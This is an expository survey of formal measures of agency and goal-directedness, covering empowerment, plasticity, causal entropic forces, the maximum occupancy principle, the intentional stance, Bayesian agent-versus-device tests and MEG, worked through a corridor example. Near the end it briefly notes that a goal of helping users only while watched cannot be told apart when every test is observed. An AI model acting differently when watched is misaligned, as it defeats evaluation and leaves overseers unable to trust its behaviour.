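Empowerment concerns the effect of actions on observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as the effect of observations on actions. It measures both with directed information, which counts only the information earlier events provide about later ones. Because an agent and its environment exchange signals, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

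Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't have the highest possible plasticity and the highest possible empowerment over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and a coin flip sets the light, so the mouse can learn a great deal but has no control. The lever works more often in each successive room. In the last room it always works, so the mouse fully controls the light but can't learn anything from it. An agent can still alternate between periods of learning and control.

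They also suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has both empowerment and plasticity. A system whose actions never depend on its observations has no plasticity, which excludes the robot and the random walker. No agent has plasticity in an environment without chance, so the planner's plasticity depends on how the reward is placed. It is 0 if the reward is always on the right, and 1 bit if a coin flip places the reward before each run. The instructed walker also has 1 bit of plasticity if its instruction counts as an observation.

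Requiring both plasticity and empowerment therefore picks out the planner and the instructed walker, provided the tester uses the empowerment each walker could have. A planner that has seen the reward has no empowerment under its own policy, because its observations already determine its actions. The requirement is easy enough to meet that a thermostat passes, since a thermostat responds to the weather and can affect the room's temperature. Plasticity also does not require learning, which Kagan and colleagues consider essential to agency.

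## Causal entropic forces and behaviour that keeps futures open

Empowerment measures how many futures a system could choose between, regardless of what it then does. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that adaptive systems act to keep as many futures open as possible. They modelled this tendency as a physical force and simulated simple objects under it, some of which appeared to use tools and cooperate. The proposal seems opposite to the idea that agents steer many starting points to few outcomes.

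### From path entropy to a force

An entropic force pushes a system toward states that can arise in more ways. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones. The force is F = T∇S, where T is the temperature, S is the entropy and the gradient ∇S points in the direction of the fastest increase in entropy.

Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced arrangements with paths. The causal path entropy of a state x over a horizon τ is

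S(x, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x),

where the sum covers every path of duration τ that starts at x. The constant k only sets the units. The causal entropic force is then

F(x, τ) = T_c ∇S(x, τ),

where the "causal path temperature" T_c sets the strength of the force. It pushes the system toward nearby states with a greater diversity of paths ahead of them.

The force is zero if the horizon is zero, if the system moves in the same way everywhere, or if nothing in the system or its environment is random. Path entropy can differ completely from empowerment, although a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *link causal entropic forces* called the idea of causal entropic forces essentially identical to empowerment. A robot running a fixed program in a deterministic maze can follow only one path, so its path entropy is zero, but its motors may give it a lot of empowerment. If random gusts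 determine where the robot goes regardless of what it does, it has high path entropy and no empowerment.

A continuous system has too many paths to list, so a simulation has to sample them. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's model, heat from the surroundings gives the system a new random push at short intervals. They show that the force is then an average of the possible first pushes, weighted by the diversity of the paths that each makes reachable. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, give an explicit recipe for a similar force on moving discs:

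1. Simulate many random paths from the disc's present position, and record the first push on each.
2. Measure the size of each path by the average squared distance of its points from their centre.
3. Divide each size by the average size, take the logarithm, and multiply it by the first push.
4. Average the results over all the paths, scale the average by the chosen strength, and apply it to the disc.

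If there is a wall on the left, paths that begin with a push to the left tend to hit it and spread out less than paths that begin with a push to the right. The average force therefore points away from the wall.

### The four demonstrations

Wissner-Gross and Freer first simulated a particle in a two-dimensional box, with the force acting in both dimensions. The particle moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Their second system was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, but it swung the pole up and kept it balanced. They explain that an upright pole can swing to any other angle using little energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit its range of speeds.

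The third system was modelled on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal, a small disc for the tool, and another small disc for an object stuck in a tube too narrow for the large disc. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the tool into the tube and released the object. The entropy included the paths of all three discs, so releasing the object made many new paths possible.

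In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments could each push on one end of a string to bring an object within reach. The researchers chose the masses and drag so that pushing together worked much better than pushing alone, and started the discs in unequal positions so that they had to coordinate their timing. A separate force acted on each disc. The discs lined up, pushed together and then knocked the object about.

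These behaviours appeared when the force was strong compared with the system's own mechanics and the horizon was long enough. For the cart, the force had to supply enough energy to lift the pole, and the horizon had to be long enough for the pole to swing through half a circle. The calculation used the true mechanics of each simulated world, which an animal would have to learn.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis criticised the work soon after it appeared. *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) reports their objection that the physics was "made up", since real particles don't look ahead. Ball, a science writer, answers that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under a different law. But he agrees that a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, went too far in presenting the method as a powerful new kind of AI that could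 trade stocks and reproduce complex human behaviour.

The choice of puzzles is a more serious problem for a theory of agency. Solving either animal puzzle also frees an extra object to move. A real chimpanzee that gets food out of a tube then eats it, which leaves one fewer object to move. The simulated disc can only keep hitting the object, so the demonstration reproduces the retrieval but not the chimpanzee's reason for it.

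### Whether the force exists

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force in these examples should be exactly zero. If time is divided into small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. Each step's entropy depends only on the strength of the noise, not on how far the step carries the particle or what it can reach from there. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, every starting state has the same path entropy, so there is no gradient to produce a force.

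Walls don't change this if the particle bounces off them elastically, because each bouncing path is a mirror image of one that would have gone straight through. Treating time as continuous doesn't solve the problem either, because the entropy becomes infinite, and a finite measure requires comparison with a reference motion that Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. Kappen allows a possible exception when some variables are hidden, because the entropy then no longer splits into separate steps. This might explain the two animal puzzles but not the particle or the pole.

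The corridor shows the same effect. A walker in it has 16 possible sequences of four moves, and each produces a different path, even at the walls. If the walker moves at random, its path entropy is 4 bits in every cell, so the predicted force is zero everywhere.

Now suppose that the walls are springy, so that a walker in cell 0 ends up in cell 1 whether it goes right or tries to go left and bounces. The path entropies of the five cells become 2.5, 3, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 bits, and the force points to the middle, as it did for the particle in the box. But if the observer also records which way the walker tried to go, all 16 paths are distinct again and the force disappears. The springy corridor has a force only because the observer did not record the attempted direction, which is Kappen's exception.

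The method used by Hornischer and colleagues produces a force near walls because it replaces the probability of a path with the path's size. A simulation can therefore push a particle toward open space even when the exact path entropy is the same everywhere. In that case, the push comes from giving more weight to larger paths, and the formula for path entropy doesn't explain it.

### Open and closed futures

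A system can keep its futures open and still converge. Path entropy depends on all the paths that random pushes could produce from the present state, while a convergence test counts the end states that the system actually reaches. In the simulations, the force moves the particle to the centre of the box and the pole to the upright position. If it does so from most starting states, both systems would score highly for convergence. For example, an observer can predict that the balanced pole will stay up even though it could fall in any direction.

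Another possible reconciliation is that keeping options open is useful to an agent whose goals are not yet fixed. Wissner-Gross and Freer similarly argue that it prepares a system for changes in its environment. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, give the example of a gazelle that flees a lion into open ground, where it has several escape routes, rather than into a dead end.

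To test this idea in the corridor, suppose the planner is waiting for a coin flip that decides which end has the reward. If it has only two steps to reach the reward after the flip, it should wait in cell 2, from which it can reach either end in time. From any other cell it can reach at most one end. After the flip it should go straight to the reward and give up its other options. If there is no deadline, cell 2 has no advantage, because the average distance to the two ends is two steps from every cell.

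Path entropy is the same in every cell, so it doesn't favour the middle even with a deadline. It includes all paths, although only those that reach an end could matter to the planner. Uncertainty about goals is therefore a reason to keep the options a likely goal would need, but not to maximise the total number of options.

The theory of causal entropic forces also doesn't explain what agents do once they have a goal. Hornischer and colleagues describe a chess player's strategy as maximising her future moves without losing her king. But a good player will sacrifice her queen, and most of her available moves with it, if that forces checkmate. Defenders could reply that winning opens up more options after the game. They could defend almost any choice this way with a long enough time horizon, though, so a fair test has to fix the horizon in advance.

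### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to use as many paths as possible over the long run, instead of merely keeping them available. Food and safety matter only because they let the agent keep moving. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

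V(s) = expected Σ γᵗ [α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,a)],

where H(A|s) is the uncertainty in its choice of action and H(S′|s,a) is the uncertainty in what happens next. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and the discount γ, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that only entropy meets three conditions on a measure of occupancy: rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

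An agent that dies has no further choices, so the principle produces a drive to survive without any reward for surviving. Suppose there is a pit just past the left end of the corridor, and a walker in cell 0 has four moves left. If we ignore the discount and count only the entropy of actions, the best policy chooses each move in proportion to the number of paths that follow it. Going left leaves one path, which is to stay in the pit, while going right leaves seven, so the walker goes right with probability 7/8. With eight moves left, it would step into the pit on its next move with probability 1/79, compared with 1/2 for the random walker.

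In the first experiment, agents moved around a grid of four rooms with food in one corner of each. They lost one unit of energy per step and died if they ran out. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the maximum occupancy agent with a random walker and an agent rewarded for finding food. The researchers made the rewarded agent take random actions just often enough that it survived as long as the maximum occupancy agent. The rewarded agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died before it got far. The maximum occupancy agent visited all four rooms, but went to the food with little or no variation when its energy was low.

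Next, the researchers put a simulated mouse in a grid with a cat, an obstacle and one source of food. The mouse learned to lure the cat around the obstacle and then reach the food. The maximum occupancy mouse circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive made up to 90% of its circuits clockwise. With a cart and pole, the maximum occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side without letting it fall, but the rewarded agent kept it nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot trained without any reward learned to walk, jump and spin.

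The maximum occupancy principle differs from empowerment most clearly in how it treats uncertainty. Empowerment subtracts any uncertainty that remains about the result of an action, while the maximum occupancy principle ignores it if β is zero and rewards it if β is positive. An agent that maximises empowerment also tends to find the state with the most options and stay there. In the same tests, empowerment-maximising agents went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and kept the pole upright. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that agents driven by causal entropy also tend to stay put.

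Rewarding uncertainty can have odd effects. When one of the four rooms moved agents about at random, a higher β attracted agents to it, though those that gave more weight to the future spent less time there. In another experiment, the agent could open a fence to let a pet roam at random. It left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and almost all the time when β equalled α. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would presumably do the same for a bouncing ball, since it gains only from the variety of the pet's positions.

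*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything and have to act on their beliefs. These agents also switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

In these experiments, whether an agent's futures appear open or closed depends partly on what the observer records. The agent's exact path is hard to predict, but an observer can be fairly confident that it will eat before it starves. Similarly, Kasparov's moves in a chess game are harder to predict than his win.

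### From generating behaviour to detecting agents

Both theories are rules for producing behaviour. To use the causal entropic force as a detector, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the state variables and the horizon, and model how the system would move under random pushes alone.
2. Estimate the path entropy of each state and calculate the predicted force.
3. Record how the system actually moves from each state, and subtract the average movement expected without the force.
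4. Use some of the states to estimate T_c, and check whether the predicted force matches the movement in the others.

In the original corridor, the predicted force is zero. The third step matters at the ends, where even the random walker moves inward on average because the wall stops half of its moves. The results from cell 2 are simpler:

| Walker | Average first step (cells to the right) | Different four-step paths over many runs |
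|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 1 |
| Robot | 1 | 1 |
| Planner | 1 | 1 |
| Instructed walker | 0 | 2 |
| Random walker | 0 | 16 |

The random walker fits the theory perfectly. The instructed walker fits it only if the tester looks at the average step and ignores the paths. The planner doesn't fit, because it moves steadily right even though no entropic force pushes it that way. The maximum occupancy principle gives the same result, since its best policy in this corridor is to choose left or right with equal probability. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that their agent becomes a random walker in any simple open space.

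This casts some doubt on Kagan and colleagues' suggestion that maximum occupancy agents could be said to have more agency than reward-maximising agents, because their actions come from internal drivers and are more flexible. In the corridor, the suggestion would give the random walker more agency than the planner. A designer also chooses the weights on entropy, just as they would choose a reward, so entropy is not obviously more internal than reward.

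A tester can also compare the probabilities that different theories give to whole runs. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* treats the causal entropic principle as a statement of ignorance, in which every available future path is equally likely, and uses it to predict the choices of individuals in groups. In the corridor, this assumption gives each of the planner's runs a probability of 1/16, while the hypothesis that the planner goes to the reward gives each run a probability of 1. After ten runs, the evidence favours the reward hypothesis by about a trillion to one. A tester could therefore reject the entropic theory for a particular system quite quickly, but this would only show that the system doesn't maximise its options, not that it isn't an agent.

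A good fit is also weak evidence of agency. A ball in a round bowl rolls to the centre, just as the particle in the box did. The tester could tell the two apart by moving one wall of the box or one side of the bowl's rim. This would shift the point farthest from the edges. The particle should follow that point, but the ball would still roll to the lowest point.

Patterns in groups are similarly ambiguous. Hornischer and colleagues simulated 800 discs, which scattered when their imagined paths were short, formed chains when the paths were longer, and formed a honeycomb when the paths were longer still. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), agents that maximised a related entropy moved together like flocks of birds or shoals of fish. But *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that cannot look ahead and still organise themselves into a large, polymer-like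 structure. An ordinary entropic force causes this, arising from the agents' local arrangement and a limit on how many neighbours each can attach to.

Maximum occupancy agents behave more distinctively, acting in varied ways when they are safe and directly when they are short of energy. A tester could look for this pattern by changing how much energy a system has. However, a program with two instructions, to wander at random and to head for food when energy falls below a threshold, would also pass. The tester would have to add new dangers, such as the cat, to find out whether the system adjusts to anything its programmer didn't anticipate.

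## Deciding whether a system is better described as an agent or a device

To help decide whether the planner is an agent, the observer can also describe it in two ways, once as pursuing a goal and once without mentioning a goal, and check which description predicts its behaviour better. This approach grew out of Dennett's work on the intentional stance.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

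Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the machine's physical state. One taking the design stance works from the program, assuming that every part functions as intended. One taking the intentional stance predicts the move that would be most rational given the machine's goals and information.

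Only the physical stance can predict what a flooded or broken computer will do, but using it to predict a chess move would take far too much calculation. The design stance fails if the program is too complicated even for its programmers to follow. A human opponent therefore does best to take the intentional stance and treat the machine as a rational player. Dennett considers the choice pragmatic, so the same person can take the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while improving it and the physical stance while repairing it.

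In *True Believers*, Dennett adds that any system the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He also shows that the stance works even for lightning. An electrician explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants the best route to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. It would be odd to call lightning an agent because of this, so a test of agency needs to check whether the intentional stance predicts better than the alternatives, not just whether it predicts well.

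### Comparing the two descriptions

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this comparison into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device description gives the system's mapping from inputs to outputs directly, without mentioning a goal, while an agent description states what the system optimises.

They take three examples from Dennett. An observer who says a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws give the simpler prediction. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Their game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Describing it as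 a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

Their test domain is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the probability of the triangle's moves if it is a device. The device reacts to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations. The observer doesn't know its rule and has to learn it from the log. The first time a situation occurs, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the device makes the same move each time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 on the second occasion and 1/2 on the third.
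2. Find the probability of the moves if it is an agent. Each balloon is equally likely to be the goal, and the observer works out the best moves toward it from every cell. The agent may make mistakes at any rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely in advance. If there is always one best move and the agent makes it on k of T steps, the probability for that goal is (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T,k)], where C(T,k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Ten best moves out of ten have a probability of 1/11, and a particular sequence with one mistake has 1/330.
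3. Apply Bayes' rule. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | log) = P(log | agent) / [P(log | agent) + P(log | device)].

People often change their minds halfway, which step 2 would treat as a long series of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues therefore also tried a "switching prior", in which the agent has a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at time step t. Changes become less likely over time, so this assumption makes predictions only slightly worse for an agent that never changes its goal.

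The results below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction. Each increase of 1 means the recorded behaviour is about 2.7 times less probable.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 300 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
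| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 100 billion to 1 for device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (switching prior) | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

The roundabout route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta one, because it is much longer and a device would have to behave in a complicated way to follow it. Without the switching prior, the agent's score on the fifth path is 92.1, and the verdict changes to a device, with odds of about a trillion to one.

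On the random path, giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The posterior of 0.92 for a device therefore means only that the device description is less bad than the agent description. A tester should check both against a simple baseline before reporting a verdict.

These experiments are also a weak test of the method, because the researchers chose the paths and nothing inside the triangle made it an agent or a device. The results match what most people would say about such paths, but they don't show that the method can correctly classify a system whose inner workings are known.

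### The corridor's scores

Suppose the tester considers two goals in the corridor, reaching the left end and reaching the right end, and only one kind of device, which moves right with the same unknown chance at every step. Four moves right have a probability of 1/5 under the device, averaged over all possible chances, and also 1/5 under each goal, averaged over all error rates. The posterior probability of an agent is therefore 1/2.

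The same tie holds for every sequence of moves. An agent that wants the right end and errs on a tenth of its steps goes right nine times out of ten, just like a device with a 0.9 chance of going right. For r moves right and l moves left, both descriptions give a probability of r! l! / (r + l + 1)!, so all five walkers score 1/2. The tester can't infer the goal either, because an agent that wants the left end but errs at every step also keeps going right. Capping the error rate at one half would let the tester infer the goal but wouldn't break the tie, because agents with the two goals would together still match every possible device.

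Moving the reward does break it. Suppose each walker makes two runs, with the reward first at the right end and then at the left, and the tester adds "reach the reward" as a third goal.

| Walker | Average posterior probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| Ball | 0.40 |
| Robot | 0.40 |
| Planner | 0.96 |
| Instructed walker | 0.68 |
| Random walker | 0.52 |

The planner scores highly because a device with one fixed chance of going right is unlikely to produce four moves right and then four left. The instructed walker scores 0.40 if it receives the same instruction twice and 0.96 if it receives different ones. With different instructions, it may go to the reward both times by luck, or to the wrong end both times, which looks like an agent that always chooses the wrong end. More runs would usually show that this was a coincidence.

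However, the planner's posterior falls to 0.49 if the device can also react to where the reward is, because "go right if the reward is on the right, otherwise go left" is a simple rule, like the thermostat's.

To separate the descriptions again, the environment has to be varied enough that one goal requires different moves in many situations, as in a maze where the reward moves about. Suppose a walker with two possible moves meets ten different situations once each, and always makes the move that suits one particular goal out of four. Under the description of a device that has to learn each situation separately, this behaviour has a probability of 1/1,024. Under the agent description, the probability is at least 1/44, since the goal has a prior of 1/4 and ten correct moves out of ten have a probability of 1/11. The odds are then at least 23 to 1 for an agent.

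The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a similar "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, each triggered by a different sensory input. These behaviours probably have no physiological feature in common that sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour, so describing them all as seeking food adds something missing from the mechanical account. A thermostat with only one response to cold wouldn't meet this condition.

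### Devices that contain agents

The verdict depends heavily on which devices the tester considers, so one option is to include every device that a computer program can describe. Each program of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, so that simpler devices count for more. This is a version of the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964.

Orseau and colleagues point out a problem with this. One possible program is an interpreter that takes any goal, works out the best move and makes it. If the interpreter is c bits long, describing an agent as a device takes only c more bits than describing it by its goal, so the odds for an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the log is. The limit also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planner that takes 3 bits to call, the odds could never exceed 8 to 1.

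A speed prior reduces this problem by also giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. An interpreter that searches through many possible futures is slow, so a device that contains one gets less weight. But the agent description isn't penalised for the same planning, so almost anything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, which gives a goal of n bits a weight of 2^−2n. They offer this only as an example, and there is no obvious reason why doubling would be the right amount.

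### Agents that imitate devices

An agent can also imitate a device if its goal is to do exactly what the device would do. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal together as a "teleo-environment", an imagined world that responds to the system's actions and in which some event counts as success. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's policy maximises the probability that success occurs at least once in that world.

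*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every deterministic policy is the only best policy in some such world. The observer can imagine a world in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. A policy that involves chance can't be the only best one, because it mixes deterministic policies that would do equally well. In the corridor, the ball therefore qualifies as easily as the planner, since an observer can say the ball believes that one step to the left would make success impossible.

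McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to anyone, including Orseau and colleagues, who hopes to detect agents from special features of their behaviour. The challenge doesn't defeat the Bayesian method, because a goal that just lists the behaviour is no simpler than the behaviour itself, as with Yudkowsky's coin flips. But it shows that the method depends entirely on its penalty for complicated goals. McGregor and colleagues have no such penalty and acknowledge that they can't yet say which attributions are better than others. They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation.

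They also show that a rational agent may seem to have odd beliefs. Suppose someone posts an urgent letter that has a 90% chance of arriving, and they can't find out whether it did. Anything more they do matters only if it was lost, so they should plan as if it was. An observer who expected them to act on the 90% would misread their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule "value-laden filtering": updating on the evidence and also on the assumption that success hasn't happened yet. Under some memory limits, even this rule fails and the best policy may be random.

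### Reading internal states as beliefs

An observer with access to a system's internals can impose a stricter condition. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider machines with an internal state that changes with each input and determines the output. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent receives signals about a hidden state but can't see it directly. The observer assigns a belief about the hidden state to each internal state and then checks two things:

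- Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- Every output must be the best action for the current belief.

In one example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden state is of type 1. If the number is 0 and the machine receives signal 1, its rule changes the number to 0.25, the same value that Bayes' rule gives. The machine changes its output when the number passes 0.1188, and this is the best policy for a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978.

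This condition tests consistency, not prediction. The beliefs don't have to be true, and Biehl and Virgo leave the machine's real surroundings out of the test. The condition is too strict for most trained systems, which at best approximate Bayes' rule, and too easy for very simple ones. The robot in the corridor passes if the observer says it believes the world has only one possible state and values going right. A stone passes in the same way if the observer says it values staying still. Consistency therefore seems most useful for checking a proposed interpretation of a complicated system, but the observer still needs a reason to prefer that interpretation to a mechanical one.

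The 2026 paper *Active Inference* starts with an agent whose beliefs are probabilities of hidden states and whose desires are probabilities that favour certain observations. The agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, which is lower for actions likely to lead to preferred observations or to reduce uncertainty. An observer who can inspect these parts can trace each action back to a belief and a desire.

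The paper's worked example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can enter either arm, which it then can't leave, or first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. The paper scores the agent by the empowerment that its own beliefs imply. At the start, the agent can't tell the two arms apart, so its score is 1 bit. The score rises to 1.58 bits after it visits the cue and falls to 0 bits once it is in an arm. The paper calls these intermediate, high and low agency. But the agent and its desires are the same throughout, so the scores reflect its situation and knowledge, not whether it is an agent.

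The account also makes irrationality impossible by definition. Under this account, an agent's strange behaviour can come from wrong beliefs or unusual preferences, but never from the way it chooses. That is acceptable for a system built to this design. For any other system, the observer would first have to show that the design fits, but an observer with enough freedom to choose the beliefs and preferences could make it fit almost any behaviour.

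These approaches all assume that someone has already separated the system from its environment. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, works instead with cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed local rules, in which an agent is just a pattern of cells. Oesterheld's ethical aim is to define how well a world satisfies the preferences of those in it, so he takes the agent as given and uses Bayes' rule to infer its utility function. Deciding whether a pattern is an agent at all would also require comparing it with a device.

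### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measures of goal-directedness partly on the grounds that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An observer can always add another condition to a goal and get a new goal that fits the same behaviour.

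They also argue that what an observer can find depends on the formal model. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A model with a single agent leaves this out, and models that include it quickly become too large to solve. They caution that failing to measure goal-directedness in such a model doesn't show that the system lacks it.

Defenders of the method can reply that it is openly relative. Orseau and colleagues call its result a subjective probability, and their paper's subtitle is "a relative definition of agency". Once the observer has stated the goals, devices and priors, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number. Further experiments can also distinguish between many of the goals. For example, replacing the cheese with a different piece shows whether the mouse wanted that particular one.

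This reply answers the charge that the results are arbitrary, but it leaves open which hypotheses to choose. That choice can change the verdict, and allowing for more complicated devices can make a system look more like an agent. Suppose the ball starts in cell 1 of the corridor and rolls right for four steps. If the device hypothesis gives the ball one fixed chance of going right, the posterior probability that it is an agent is 1/2. If the device can also react to a wall on its right, the probability of these moves under the device hypothesis falls from 1/5 to 1/8, because the tester now has to learn two chances instead of one. The posterior for an agent then rises to 0.62. A tester should therefore try several classes of device and report how much the answer changes.

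Some goals will remain impossible to distinguish. For example, "help the user" and "help the user while someone is watching" predict the same behaviour if someone watches every test. This is a serious limitation for developers, however carefully they state the hypotheses.

The observer's abilities matter too. The electrician who couldn't calculate the path of lightning found it useful to talk about what lightning wants, but a physicist with a good model might not. At the extreme, an observer like Dennett's Martian would never need the intentional stance. Dennett denies that this would make beliefs unreal. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he argues that human affairs contain patterns that persist despite physical disturbances, and that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires captures these patterns. An observer without the intentional stance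 would be amazed that they keep recurring.

### Look-up tables and the structure of agents

Because *Agents and Devices* uses only behaviour, it gives Block's conversation machine the same score as a person who would say the same things. It would probably classify both as agents, since a list of every stored reply is far longer than a statement of a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result for AlphaGo's policy network. Anyone who thinks an agent must plan or have a model of the world will consider that result a mistake.

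It would be less of a mistake if, in practice, only systems with the right inner workings could behave like agents. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* describes this as the question of whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like internal structure, usually including some kind of search. *Agent structure problem* calls the claim that it probably does a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet defined the terms precisely enough to prove or disprove it.

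Altair and his collaborators imagine running every possible policy in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform badly. They would like to prove that the remaining policies must have at least a certain amount of agent-like structure, meaning a model of the world that improves with experience, a part that plans and a representation of what the system values.

A look-up table is a counterexample because it can copy the behaviour of any successful policy. But it needs a row for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, a table for 20 steps needs about two million rows, and each further step doubles the number. Altair therefore also discards policies with very long descriptions, though the length limit must be high enough to keep the agents. The environments must also be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy could solve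 every one by keeping to the left-hand wall, without any planning.

Scott Garrabrant, who posed the question in 2019, suggests another answer, that perhaps only an agent-like process could have filled in the table. The agent-like structure would then be in the table's history and not in the table. This resembles the view of Kenton and colleagues that a thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. Garrabrant's answer may be right, but it gives little help to a tester who has the finished system and wants to know what it will do in a situation its maker never considered. A planner could work out a response to that situation, but a table would have no entry for it.

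A language model can't be a complete look-up table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible sequences of just five tokens, far more than the number of parameters in any model. But a model could still work partly like one. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, posted in March 2026, suggests that models rely on a huge number of simple circuits and that passing information from one word to the next is a bottleneck for general search. Commenters replied that later words can also draw on the model's internal states from earlier ones, and that many simple steps together may amount to real reasoning. A model may still plan by chaining circuits together, even if each circuit works like an entry in a table.

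## Scoring behaviour against a hypothesised goal

Orseau and colleagues calculate the odds that a system is an agent rather than a device. A tester who has a particular goal in mind can instead use maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better that goal predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues introduced MEG in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), also starting from Dennett's intentional stance. MEG is a matter of degree, so it doesn't divide systems into agents and non-agents.

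### From a goal to a prediction

A goal alone doesn't predict much, because systems differ in how well they pursue it. A mouse that likes cheese may find it every time or only slightly more often than by chance. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a set of model policies, one for each expected utility achievable in the environment. Each is the most random (highest-entropy) policy with that expected utility.

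Choosing the most random policy avoids adding assumptions that the goal doesn't imply. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding when the cheese is on the right and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the left. The most random policy with the same success rate goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on.

The tester finds the model policy that best predicts the system's decisions, then subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

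MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ (log π*(D | observations) − log(1/|D|)) ].

Here π is the system's own policy and π* can be any of the model policies. The sum covers every decision D, where |D| is the number of options at that decision. The expectation E_π averages over what happens when the system follows π.

Suppose the mouse can see which side the cheese is on, moves without slipping, and has a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision like this, the model policies have the form

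π*(d) = exp(βu(d)) / Σ exp(βu(d′)),

where u(d) is the expected utility of option d. The number β, called the rationality parameter, is 0 for random choices and grows as the choices get closer to optimal. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 2 and also gives this move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

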